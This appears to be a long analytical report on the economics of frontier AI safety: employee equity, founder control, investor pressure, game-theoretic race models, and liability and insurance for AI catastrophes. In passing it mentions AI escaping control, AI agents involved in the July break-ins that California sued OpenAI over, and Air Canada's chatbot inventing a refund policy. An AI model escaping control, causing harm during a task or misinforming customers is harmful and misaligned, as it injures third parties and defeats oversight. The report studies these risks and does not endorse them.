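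Roberto Tallarita, a law professor at Harvard, told NPR that stakes of this size could influence how staff approach safety decisions. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, expects the new wealth to "raise the temperature and egos and sense of stakes". Both concerns are reasonable, but the money could also make people more careful. An engineer with nearly all her savings in Anthropic shares would be hurt far more by the company's failure than a diversified investor would. She has good reason to fear a disaster that would destroy the company, but also a delay that would let a competitor overtake it.

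Anthropic announced its November pause on new advanced models while most staff shares were still locked up, so employees could not sell those shares before the price reacted. This is mild evidence that the company will act against its staff's short-term interests, though executives may have expected investors to admire their caution.

Less is public about OpenAI's staff. In October 2025 the company let current and former employees sell shares at a valuation of $500 billion, and some sold part of their holdings, for a total of $6.6 billion. Meta's employees receive shares in a public company and can generally sell them soon afterward, so they have less reason to care when any one model is released.

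### Promises to give the money away

About half of Anthropic's staff have pledged shares to charity, and the company adds up to three shares for each share pledged. It has also put 846.8 million shares, worth about $74 billion at $87.64 each, into its own Public Benefit Fund. Canelakes estimates that the fund, the staff pledges and the matching shares are worth about $144 billion in total. A $10 fall in the share price would reduce that total by roughly $16 billion.

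People who plan to give their money away thus have another reason to want a high share price. Someone who plans to spend it on vaccines may feel that each extra dollar on the share price saves lives, and this could bias a decision more than greed would, because it feels like a duty. Anthropic's board may also give the fund another 2% of the company for every 50% rise in value above a set starting point. If the starting point is the $83 offering price, as TechCrunch reported, the first increase would come at about $124.50 a share. Nonprofits that hope for some of this money, including those that study AI risk, may become slower to criticise Anthropic.

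The OpenAI Foundation has a similar interest in growth. Its holdings were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, including $26.8 billion in rights to OpenAI shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The foundation made about $41 million in grants that year, so nearly all of the charity it promises still depends on OpenAI's future value.

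Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* that Anthropic's seven founders own about 240 million shares each. At $87.64 a share, each stake is worth about $21 billion. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion in total at the offering price. Anthropic's prospectus describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, so nobody could force a founder to honor the pledge. Founders who do would still have about $4 billion each.

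People who give away shares can still keep voting power. According to Rijo, two charities that own Anthropic shares have irrevocably given their votes to Dario Amodei.

Ownership records show who would gain financially from a decision, but not why someone made it. Sam Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI, though he was already leading one of the fastest expansions in business history. Amodei paused releases with about $21 billion at stake. Founders may also want influence, scientific fame, victory over a rival or a safer world, and money can matter less to people who already have more than they could spend.

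### Does founder control protect long-term thinking?

Anthropic gave its founders extra votes to help insulate them from outside shareholders, according to people who spoke to The Information (*Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*). The argument is that founders who can't be outvoted can wait for long-term results even when ordinary shareholders are focused on the next quarter.

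*Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) includes an example from Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley. When Elon Musk offered far more for Twitter in 2022 than its advisers thought it was worth, the directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they had thought him the wrong owner. Nobody could buy Anthropic that way without its founders' agreement. Before trading began, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that the company's systems were safe, and said it would "not bend to either business nor political pressure". The pause eleven days later fits that promise.

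But the same votes would protect him if he ended the pause too early. The founders together have a narrow majority of the general vote and own only about 9% of Anthropic, so other shareholders would bear about 91% of the loss from a failed gamble. The trust is a partial check, and NPR reports that dissolving it would take the approval of all seven founders. Musk has no such check at SpaceX, and he used his control to merge it with the indebted xAI. Outside shareholders had little power to stop the merger, which may turn out to be a good long-term bet or a bad one.

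Meta's experience suggests that voting control doesn't fully protect a founder from market pressure either. In October 2022, Gerstner's Altimeter published an open letter asking Mark Zuckerberg to cut staff and spend much less on the metaverse, his plan for virtual worlds. Zuckerberg had enough votes to ignore the letter, and he kept the project going. But Meta's share price had fallen by more than half that year, and two weeks after the letter he announced 11,000 job cuts. Even when a founder controls the votes, a low share price makes it harder to attract staff and pay them in stock.

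Founder control protects a founder's plan, whether or not the plan is careful. Long-term thinking doesn't guarantee caution. A founder who believes that the first company to build very powerful AI will shape the next century might accept more danger now than an investor worried about next quarter's profit.

### Have investors acted on AI safety?

Investors have rarely pressed AI developers on safety in public, and the evidence is thin. The known conditions on Anthropic's financing concern revenue, chip deliveries and rent. An investor could make its money conditional on an outside safety review, but no clear example has surfaced.

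Shareholder proposals are mostly about money too. SOC Investment Group, which works with union pension funds, has filed proposals at Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle to find out how much their AI spending earns. Its overview page, *Artificial Intelligence*, mentions possible existential risks to society, but these proposals are about returns. SOC Investment Group (2026) wants Amazon to estimate the revenue it would need to match its returns of the past ten years. Publishing that estimate might discourage wasteful spending, which would relieve some of the pressure to release models, but executives might also treat the estimate as a target.

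A campaign at Alphabet was more closely related to safety. Nolan (2026) reports in *World’s largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight* that investors managing $1.15 trillion asked the company to explain how it monitors governments' use of its cloud and AI services. But they were worried about what customers do with the technology, and weren't asking Alphabet to delay a model.

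Such proposals would struggle to pass even if most outside investors agreed with them. Shareholder proposals of all kinds received average support of 27.9% in 2026 (Randall, 2026, *Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low*). At Meta, where Zuckerberg has about 60% of the votes, a proposal he opposed would need about 70% of the other votes just to reach that average. At Anthropic, a proposal the founders opposed would fail even if every other voting shareholder supported it.

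Investors can still sell their shares, and Tallarita expects them to do so when safety decisions hurt profits. So far, the clearest share-price reactions have been to spending and growth. Amazon's shares fell 7% after its third-quarter results, a drop that SOC Investment Group attributes to capital spending nearly $19 billion above analysts' estimates. Mowshowitz estimates from prediction markets that Anthropic's expected value fell about 4% when its third-quarter revenue disappointed people.

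Anthropic's pause is an early test of that prediction on a public company that does little except AI, but an imperfect one. The shares fell 8.5% on their second day of trading. On the third, they fell another 1.4% while the Nasdaq rose about 6%. A move of a few percent after a safety announcement would be hard to distinguish from these swings. Even a large fall would be ambiguous, because investors might have disliked the delay or concluded that the company's models were more dangerous than they had thought.

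## Economic models of competition between developers

Economists use simple mathematical games to work out when competition would push a careful developer to hurry. A game specifies the choices open to each firm and the payoff from every combination of choices. In an equilibrium, no firm could do better by changing only its own choice. A game can show which facts determine whether a developer would hurry, though it can't predict what a real board will do.

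### Two firms and one prize

Suppose two firms compete for a prize worth 100, and each must decide whether to be careful or fast. At equal speeds, each firm has a 50% chance of winning. A fast firm beats a careful one 80% of the time. The probability of a disaster that destroys the prize is 2% if both firms are careful, 6% if only one is fast and 10% if both are.

A firm's expected payoff is the prize multiplied by its chance of winning and by the chance of avoiding a disaster.

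| | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firm is careful | 100 × 0.5 × 0.98 = 49 | 100 × 0.2 × 0.94 = 18.8 |
| Firm is fast | 100 × 0.8 × 0.94 = 75.2 | 100 × 0.5 × 0.90 = 45 |

Going fast raises a firm's payoff from 49 to 75.2 if its rival is careful, and from 18.8 to 45 if its rival is fast. Each firm therefore goes fast whatever it expects the other to do. Even though both firms judge the risk correctly, each ends up with 45 instead of the 49 it would have had if both had been careful.

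The outcome depends on how much speed helps. If a fast firm beat a careful one only 52% of the time, going fast against a careful rival would yield 48.9, slightly less than the 49 from also being careful. Staying careful against a fast rival would yield 45.1, slightly more than the 45 from also going fast. Both firms would therefore be careful. Above about 52.1%, both would go fast, so even a small advantage from speed is enough to start this race.

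A greater danger can turn the race into a problem of trust. Suppose one fast firm raised the chance of disaster to 40%, and two fast firms raised it to 45%. Against a careful rival, a firm would then get 48 from going fast, less than the 49 from staying careful. Against a fast rival, it would get 27.5 from going fast but only 12 from staying careful. Each firm would therefore do best by copying the other. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) describes a race between countries to build superintelligence as the same kind of problem, in which each country would prefer that all hold back and races only if it believes that others will race.

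If a disaster also causes harm of 10,000 to outsiders, their expected loss is 200 when both firms are careful and 1,000 when both are fast. If both firms would otherwise go fast, an agreement to be careful would gain them 8 in total and outsiders 800, a hundred times as much. Even with the agreement, the expected harm of 200 would be twice the value of the prize, so the race would be worth holding only if the technology also brought outsiders large benefits.

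### The original model of an AI race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that much later work builds on. Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the AI first. That team avoids disaster with probability *s*.

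The winner of a successful race gets a payoff of 1, and the losers get 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A disaster leaves everyone with 0. Teams don't mind who wins when enmity is 0, but at 1 they find a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, every team chooses a safety level of *s* = *μ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. Safety falls as enmity (*e*) or the number of teams (*n*) rises. It increases with *μ*, the range of possible capabilities, because taking fewer precautions helps a team less when teams differ widely in ability.

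If every team knows every team's capabilities, the strongest team takes just enough risk to stay ahead of the second strongest. Its safety level is the gap between their capabilities divided by *e*, again capped at 1. It therefore takes large risks when it is barely ahead and can be completely safe when its lead is big.

With *μ* at 1.5, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
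| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |

Risk is lowest in every row when teams don't know their own or their rivals' capabilities. A team that learns it is weak, or nearly tied with a rival, gains a reason to take more risk. Lower enmity between teams reduces risk in all three cases, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity through shared discoveries, joint projects or mergers.

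Their warning about information depends on teams choosing their safety level only once, so a team can't see that a rival has slowed down and then slow down too.

### When firms can watch each other and wait

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their development speed at any moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (a race). Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed *g*, which is slower than racing. There is no risk of disaster while the more advanced firm's capability is at or below the safety level. Above that level, the risk generally grows with the gap and continues during a pause until safety catches up. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

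One unit of capability raises a firm's own profits at a rate *α* and lowers its rival's at a smaller rate *β*. Firms that race gain an extra 1 − *g* of capability per period compared with firms that keep pace with safety. If both race, each firm's profits therefore grow faster by (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). If a rival is going to race anyway, a firm that slows down gives up growth of (1 − *g*)*α*. These two figures divide the results into three ranges:

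| Risk from racing | What happens in equilibrium |
| --- | --- |
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Firms starting level with safety can't keep pace with it permanently |
| Between the two figures | Both racing and pacing are possible |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Pacing is possible, but racing in all circumstances is not |

The risk here is a single rate that summarises all the danger a racing firm would face, starting from the safety level. In one example, *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and *g* is one half, so the dividing lines are 0.5 and 1. At a risk of 0.9, for each unit of initial profit, two tied firms would each earn 0.40 if both paced and 0.345 if both raced. But a firm with a slight lead that slowed down alone against a rival that always races would earn only 0.340. Executives who say no company can slow down alone could therefore be right even when every company would benefit from slowing down together.

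In the pacing equilibrium, two tied firms race while they are below the safety level, the limit of what they know how to control. At that level, both advance at speed *g*. If they are slightly above it, both pause until safety catches up. Beyond a certain distance, they race again, because a pause would take too long and they would remain in danger throughout. Faster safety research and greater patience both make pacing easier to sustain.

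Hidden progress makes pacing harder. If a rival can see a firm's internal models only after a delay, the firm can race in secret and build a lead before the rival responds. Provided the risk can never rise above the upper dividing line, pacing in the middle range survives only if the delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh therefore see value in outside evaluators who follow research inside a company, as METR has done at Anthropic. A pause on releases alone, like the one Anthropic announced in November, could still let a hidden lead grow if research continued.

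The earlier *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studied firms that cannot restart once they stop. In that model, danger comes from developing the technology further, not from using what already exists. If firms see immediately when a rival stops, they eventually stop at or before the point where the proportional gain in profit from advancing no longer exceeds the risk. With one set of the paper's constants, a firm whose rival never advanced past its starting point would accept a total disaster risk of about 44%, while two competing firms could accept as much as 78%.

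If two competing firms are too slow to learn that the other has stopped, both may race until disaster is certain. A firm that stops first falls behind while the danger continues, and it may not last long enough for its rival to notice and stop too.

In a version of the model where each firm suspects that its rival might never stop, the outcome also depends on trust. Very low trust always ends in disaster. At moderate trust, a modest improvement in detection speed can make things worse, because each firm then loses little by waiting for proof that the other has stopped, so neither wants to stop first. A large enough improvement solves this problem.

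### How much speed the contest adds

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tried to measure how much of a race comes from the contest for commercial leadership. In his model, several laboratories each choose a constant share of their computing power to devote to research that makes AI more capable. The laboratories go through a "takeoff" period, which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys what all of them stand to gain.

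Safety knowledge keeps growing, so one more month of delay reduces cumulative hazard, the danger added up over the whole period. A cumulative hazard of 1.39, for instance, means a 75% chance of catastrophe. Let *V* be the size of this reduction, and let *r* be the monthly discount rate, which measures how much value profits lose when they arrive a month later.

If a common rule set the same research share for every laboratory and aimed to maximise their joint payoff, it would slow them down until *V* = *r*. A laboratory acting alone stops slowing down much sooner:

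*V* = *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

Here *N* is the number of laboratories, *π* is the share of the industry's final value that goes to the winner alone, and *κ* measures how much arriving earlier improves a laboratory's odds of winning. The first term contains *N* because each laboratory counts only its own share of the harm its speed could do to the industry. The second term represents the incentive to move faster in order to win.

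With three laboratories, *r* at 0.25%, *κ* at 0.075 and *π* at one half, the right-hand side is 8.25%. Each laboratory would accept another month of delay only if the delay cut cumulative hazard by at least 0.083. Under the common rule, a cut of 0.0025 would be enough, about one thirty-third as much.

| Conditions | Computing used for research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
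| Laboratories race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each counts all the danger from its own research, but the contest remains | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| No reward for arriving first | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The chance of catastrophe is 69 percentage points higher under racing than under the common rule. Removing the contest first lowers it by 63 points, or 91% of the gap. If the laboratories already counted all the danger from their own research, removing the contest would account for only 39% of the gap. The order matters because the contest and the laboratories' failure to count all the danger make each other worse. The average of the two shares is 65%, but it fell to 44% when Gan assumed a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed instead of 75%.

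These figures describe a scenario and aren't estimates of how today's companies behave. The 18 months and the 75% come from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that racing laboratories would put half their computing into research and then chose *κ* to produce that result, so the contest's large role follows partly from that assumption. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%, no value of *κ* produces the assumed race. Surveys of AI researchers report medians of 5% to 10%, though those estimates don't assume a full-speed takeoff and so should be somewhat lower than estimates that do.

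The common rule also nearly stops capability research, which would be hard to maintain for almost six years. With a maximum delay of 12 months, the best common rule reduces the chance of catastrophe only to 47%. Any delay helps only if safety research makes progress in the meantime, and would otherwise just prolong the danger.

If one laboratory alone cut its research to the common rule's level, its two rivals would reduce theirs from 50% of computing to 35%. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 57%, about 27% of the improvement from a rule for all three. Laboratories respond to more safety spending by racing harder, which offsets some of the benefit. If each put 25% of its computing into safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe would still be 53.6%. Gan concludes that the White House accord of September 2026, which covers safety controls but sets no limit on speed, wouldn't slow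 the race.

### Why a bigger disaster may not deter anyone

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even the threat of a very large disaster may not frighten every competitor into waiting. In the model, two players can each deploy a very powerful AI worth *V* (a different *V* from Gan's) at a cost of *I*. The AI is safe with probability *π* and otherwise causes a loss of *D* to each player. The second player gets a share *S* of the value.

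The leader's payoff is (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*, and the follower's is *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*. Each player wants to go first once leading pays more than following. The expected loss from disaster, (1 − *π*)*D*, appears in both payoffs and cancels out, so the players start to race when *V* exceeds:

*I* / ((1 − 2*S*)*π*)

Suppose *I* is 10, *π* is 80%, *D* is 1,000 and the second player gets nothing. Each player then wants to deploy first once the AI is worth more than 12.5, but the leader's expected payoff is positive only above 262.5. Between those values, the leader deploys at an expected loss, and Tan calls this range the "suicide region". Doubling *D* raises its upper end to 512.5 and leaves the lower end at 12.5.

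The algebra is right, but the conclusion depends heavily on what happens if a player waits. In this model, the rival deploys immediately with the same chance of disaster, so waiting neither makes a disaster less likely nor delays it. If both players could wait, safety research would continue and *π* would rise. The model therefore describes the last moments of a race better than the years before. Tan contrasts it with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which players choose before the race begins and can keep holding back if the harm from a disaster would outweigh the advantage of being first.

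A developer has more reason to deploy first if it believes it is more careful than its rival. Suppose it thinks its AI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 70% chance. Going first would avoid an expected loss of 100, ten times the cost of deployment, so it would want to deploy first even if the AI were worth nothing to it. Anthropic's reason for dropping its promise to pause was partly similar. This reasoning is sound if the developer is in fact safer and its rival would go ahead. But if two developers each believe they are the safer one, both will hurry to deploy even though at least one of them is wrong.

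### When firms compete to be safer

Competition can also encourage safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies several firms that build products on one supplier's language model. For example, travel agencies might use the model in a chatbot that sometimes gives customers bad legal advice. Each agency faces fines or reputational damage for its own chatbot's mistakes, which it can reduce by training the model on more safety data.

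In one economic model, a firm's cost per unit of output is *a* + *b*/*x^β*, where *x* is the effective amount of safety data, *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, *b* is the cost of imperfect training and *β* measures how quickly more data helps. More safety data lowers a firm's costs by reducing accidents, which lets the firm take customers from its rivals. Some of the firm's gain is its rivals' loss, so the industry as a whole gains less than the firm does. Competition therefore leads firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit.

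With five firms, moderately similar products and *β* equal to 1, the formulas give about 53% more safety data than the level that is best for the industry. But adding firms doesn't always increase safety investment, because it also reduces each firm's profits and therefore what each can gain by preventing accidents.

A frontier developer that sells its model to other companies may invest too little in safety. Its safety work benefits every firm that uses the model, but the developer has to bargain for its fees and captures only part of that benefit.

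Tsoy excludes catastrophic risk, and the result wouldn't easily extend to it. The travel agency has a reason to prevent accidents because customers notice them and its rivals don't share the losses. But customers can't easily tell whether a model has a one-in-a-thousand or a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe. Investment can also exceed the level that maximizes the industry's profits and still be too low for people outside the industry.

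### Why the models disagree

The models give different answers mainly because they assume different rewards, different victims and different opportunities to respond.

| Model | What competitors win | Who bears the loss | Can they respond to each other? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Armstrong and colleagues | A prize, with less for losers | Every team | No, each chooses safety once |
| Fudenberg and Koh, pacing | Continuing profits, higher for the leader | Both firms | Yes, at any moment |
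| Gan | A prize, plus a stake that every laboratory keeps | Every laboratory | No, research shares stay constant |
| Tan | Nearly everything for the first | Both players equally | No, a rival deploys if one waits |
| Tsoy | Shares of an ordinary market | The firm that has the accident | Yes, between stages |

**How the prize is split.** Sharing the prize weakens the race, but the split may have to be nearly equal. In the two-firm game, both firms become careful only if the loser gets at least 46.5 of the 100. In Tan's model with the numbers above, the second player must get almost 49% before the leader waits as long as would be best for the two players combined. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adds prize-sharing to the model by Armstrong and colleagues. Sharing is difficult in practice because competitors must trust the promise to share before anyone has won.

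A disaster that would hurt every firm deters a firm less than one that would hurt only itself, because holding back doesn't protect it from a disaster caused by a rival. In Tan's example, the leader waits until the AI is worth 12.5 when the loss is shared, but would wait until it was worth 262.5 if it alone bore the loss. Tsoy's travel agencies bear their own losses, so they invest heavily in safety.

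In Armstrong and colleagues' model, knowledge of rivals is dangerous because a team can use it only to decide how big a risk to take. In models where firms can respond to each other, they can also use it to reward restraint. These models are more realistic on this point because real developers often revise their plans. An outside evaluator could confirm that a rival has paused without revealing, for example, that it is only a month behind.

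Gan's model gives another reason to share information. If every laboratory published all its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace set by the common rule. But the model covers only the danger of AI escaping control. It leaves out foreign competitors, as well as criminals who might use the findings.

Catastrophe usually becomes more likely as more firms compete. In Gan's model, its probability is 53% with two laboratories, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) similarly finds that when firms divide a fixed pool of resources, adding firms shifts resources from safety to speed. Past a certain number, firms race even though they expect winning to leave them worse off. Armstrong and colleagues find an exception when skill matters a great deal and each team knows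 only its own capability. Extra teams then make it more likely that a strong one wins without neglecting safety.

These results support mergers on safety grounds, but a merger would also concentrate power and could raise prices, which the racing models don't count.

### Which assumptions can be checked

AI isn't a winner-takes-all business today. Anthropic and OpenAI split their combined third-quarter revenue about 63% to 37%. Using the smaller share in Tan's example raises the point at which the race starts from 12.5 to about 48, still far below the 512.5 at which deployment would benefit the two players together. Current revenue is only weak evidence of how competitors would divide the value of a much more powerful AI.

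Researchers could measure how much a developer gains from releasing a model early by tracking customers after each major release. A month's lead is worth little if most customers soon switch to whichever model is best, but it could be worth a great deal if they stay for years. Such a study would need usage data that developers mostly keep private.

Company accounts provide a rough check on Gan's assumption that half of computing goes to capability research. According to Kahn's figures, Anthropic spent about four times as much on research and development as on serving customers in the first half of 2026. This suggests that capability research gets more than half, although the research and development figure includes safety work and possibly some costs other than computing.

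Evaluators could also measure the delay between internal progress and public release if developers gave them regular access. Experiments can test whether people play simplified versions of these games as the theory predicts, but the participants don't have a real company at stake.

Nobody can yet check the assumptions that matter most in these models. There is no track record from which to estimate the chance of catastrophe at a given speed of development, or the rate at which safety research would reduce it. A small change in either estimate can change a model's prediction from pacing to racing. Each developer's beliefs about its rivals are equally hard to observe, and its public statements are poor evidence because it may want competitors to think it is more careful, or more determined, than it is.

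Even if we could reliably predict that developers would pace themselves, their pace might not be safe enough for everyone else. In the racing models, firms fear a disaster only because they would lose their own profits or stakes. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also had to account for society's losses.

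## Legal and economic analysis of liability and insurance

A company that must pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent it. If a safeguard costs $3 billion and saves the company $5 billion in expected damages, the company will buy it to protect its profits, even if its executives don't care about the people at risk. The government doesn't need to know which safeguard is best, because the company can work that out.

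This reasoning assumes the company can pay. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it has too few assets to compensate its victims in full.

### When the harm exceeds the company's assets

Suppose a developer has assets of $100 billion and a 1% chance of causing $1,000 billion of harm. A precaution costing $3 billion would halve that chance.

| | Without the precaution | With the precaution | Saving |
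| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected harm to society | $10 billion | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| Expected damages the developer pays | $1 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |

Society would gain from the precaution, but the developer would spend $3 billion to save $0.5 billion. The precaution would pay for itself only if the developer had more than $600 billion in assets. Courts can't solve this problem by awarding higher damages, because a disaster would already cost the developer everything it owns.

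Insurance could restore the incentive. An insurer that covered the whole $1,000 billion and could see whether the developer had taken the precaution would have to charge at least $10 billion without it and $5 billion with it. The precaution would then save the developer more than it cost. But no developer would buy this policy voluntarily, because its own expected loss is only $1 billion, so the law would have to require it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) cites a study of oil and gas drilling by the economist Judson Boomhower as evidence that compulsory insurance can improve outcomes.

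No insurer could write a policy that large. Trout estimates that one company can buy at most about $20 billion of coverage. Adding that coverage to the example would raise the amount at stake to $120 billion and the saving from the precaution to $0.6 billion, still far below the precaution's cost.

Trout concludes that limited assets aren't the main reason large developers take too little care. He puts more weight on the race for market share, overconfident founders, and safety research that rivals can copy for free. He tested whether developers could survive a $20 billion claim. Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta easily could, and so could Anthropic and OpenAI now that they hold far more cash than in mid-2025, when he collected his figures. But the answer would be different for a much larger disaster. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) puts the health-related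 losses from Covid-19 in the United States alone at over $10 trillion, more than twice the combined value of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX at their latest share sales.

### Negligence, strict liability and proof of cause

Under negligence law, victims must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused their harm. In theory, a precaution is reasonable if it costs less than the harm it is expected to prevent, so a developer that skipped the $3 billion precaution would be negligent. Trout notes that in practice courts mostly look at what the rest of the industry does. If every developer gives outside testers ten days with a new model, a victim will struggle to prove that ten days was too short. A developer that broke its own safety policy would be easier to sue, which gives its lawyers a reason to keep the policy vague.

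Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was. US courts apply this rule to unusually dangerous activities such as blasting, but it is unsettled whether they would apply it to frontier AI.

The choice between negligence and strict liability affects which models a developer releases as well as how carefully it releases them. Suppose a developer can pay any damages, and a release would earn it $6 billion before subtracting the $3 billion cost of the precaution. Even with the precaution, the expected harm is $5 billion. Under negligence, a developer that takes the precaution owes nothing for that harm, so it releases the model and earns $3 billion. Under strict liability, it would owe damages for the harm and expect to lose $2 billion, so it does not release the model.

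Under both rules, victims must prove causation, usually by showing that the harm more likely than not wouldn't have happened without the developer's conduct. This is especially hard to show when several models offer attackers similar help. In the earlier example, where a model raises the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack from 2% to 2.1%, the chance that the model caused any given attack is only about 5% (0.1 / 2.1), so victims would lose without better evidence. The attacker's conversations with the model might provide that evidence, but a developer has no such records for a model that people run on their own computers.

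Liability is also harder to assign when other businesses build products on a developer's model. When Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, a Canadian tribunal made the airline honour it. Trout and colleagues say that without proper logs, it is often impossible to tell whether a fault in the model or a customer's configuration caused a loss. The cause is easier to identify in California's suit against OpenAI over the July break-ins, because OpenAI was running the agents itself.

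### When insurers make companies safer

Insurance can also make a company more careless because its insurer will pay for its accidents, a problem economists call moral hazard. Insurers respond by inspecting their clients, leaving them with part of each loss, charging careless ones more, or refusing to cover them. In Trout's framework, insurance reduces harm only if these efforts prevent more harm than the added carelessness causes.

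He finds that insurers try hardest to prevent accidents when they have a few large clients and could lose a great deal in one accident, because waiting to learn from losses would be too expensive. Specialist insurers do better than general ones, and mutuals, which belong to their policyholders, have the best record. Competition can discourage safety work because after one insurer pays to make a client safer, a rival can offer that client a lower price. Clear and stable law also helps insurers decide which safety measures are worth paying for.

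| Risk | What insurers did | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US nuclear power | Hired nuclear engineers, inspected plants and set prices partly by the results | Steady cover and extensive safety work |
| Cars | Paid for crash tests and lobbied for compulsory airbags | Safer cars |
| Pollution | Covered both routine pollution and disasters such as oil spills | Fewer disasters, but sometimes more routine pollution |
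| Cyberattacks | Required some basic protections, but also hired lawyers who kept damaging findings secret | Good profits, with doubtful benefits for security |
| Asbestos | Sold cover decades before most claims arrived | Price rises came too late to change behaviour |
| Terrorism | Overlooked the risk before September 2001, then withdrew cover | Governments had to step in |

These cases show that insurers can reduce harm, but not how often they do. Trout acknowledges that few studies can separate the effect of insurance from the tendency of careful people to buy more of it.

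Frontier AI meets some of Trout's conditions. It has a few rich developers and the potential for very large losses, but the law is unsettled, the technology changes quickly, and criminals may cause some of the worst harm. An insurer also saves money whenever its client wins in court, whether or not anyone is safer. So it might advise a developer's staff not to put their doubts about a model in writing, which would make it even harder for outsiders to learn how the company made a decision. Trout favours strict liability partly because it makes such legal manoeuvring less useful.

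### What developers and their customers can insure

*Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic warns in its prospectus that a catastrophic incident could exceed what insurers can cover. The company has also promised to cover other parties' losses without limit, and its insurance did not fully pay for a $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

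Less is known about other developers. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, though one source told the newspaper the figure was much lower. Alphabet and Microsoft can insure themselves through captives, which are insurance companies they own.

Ordinary business insurance may cover a developer for faulty code, bad advice, injuries or data breaches. Trout thinks it almost certainly excludes war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. Those exclusions would remove coverage for several of the disasters that safety policies are meant to prevent.

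Insurance coverage is less clear for businesses that use AI. According to Trout and colleagues, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents in March 2026 was in policies that didn't mention AI. Rosanes (2026) reports in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* that this omission could lead to disputes over claims.

Insurers are now removing the ambiguity, mostly by refusing to cover AI. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to use standard industry wording to exclude generative AI from general liability policies, and regulators have approved over 80% of the AI exclusions insurers have filed. According to *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026), the exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability cover by November, and most clients hadn't checked whether they were affected. Erin Kenneally, whose company wants to supply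 insurers with evidence for pricing AI risk, says insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding cover for it (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*). A few specialists sell policies designed for AI, with limits of up to $50 million.

Insurers have good reason to worry about many claims arriving at once. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments, so one faulty model could cause losses at thousands of clients. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses from such faults for now. A customer without this cover would probably try to recover its losses from the developer, or require the developer to promise repayment before signing a contract.

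### A compulsory policy for catastrophes

Trout proposes that the law require the few frontier developers to insure against specified catastrophes. Each would need at least about $2 billion of cover from a financially strong insurer, and the policy couldn't exclude infrastructure failure or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm. He would ban developers from getting this cover from captives, which are insurers they own, because a captive is a poor check on its owner.

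Trout would combine this with a special liability rule for catastrophes that hurt people other than the developer's customers. Liability would be strict, limited in amount, and exclusive, meaning that victims could sue only the developer, not its suppliers or customers. The limit would make the risk easier to insure, but it would write the weakness in the $100 billion example into law. Trout thinks a high enough limit would do little damage, because developers would probably take similar precautions against any loss beyond a certain size. Nobody has tested that assumption on AI companies.

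Insurers told Trout that they might offer a few hundred million dollars of such cover at an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the limit, but that cover would become scarce well above $500 million. He therefore wants governments to encourage developers to form a mutual insurer, and to threaten to make insurers offer joint cover if the developers don't. Members would pay for one another's accidents, so each would have a reason to insist that the others were careful. But they might also be tempted to impose costly rules on a smaller rival.

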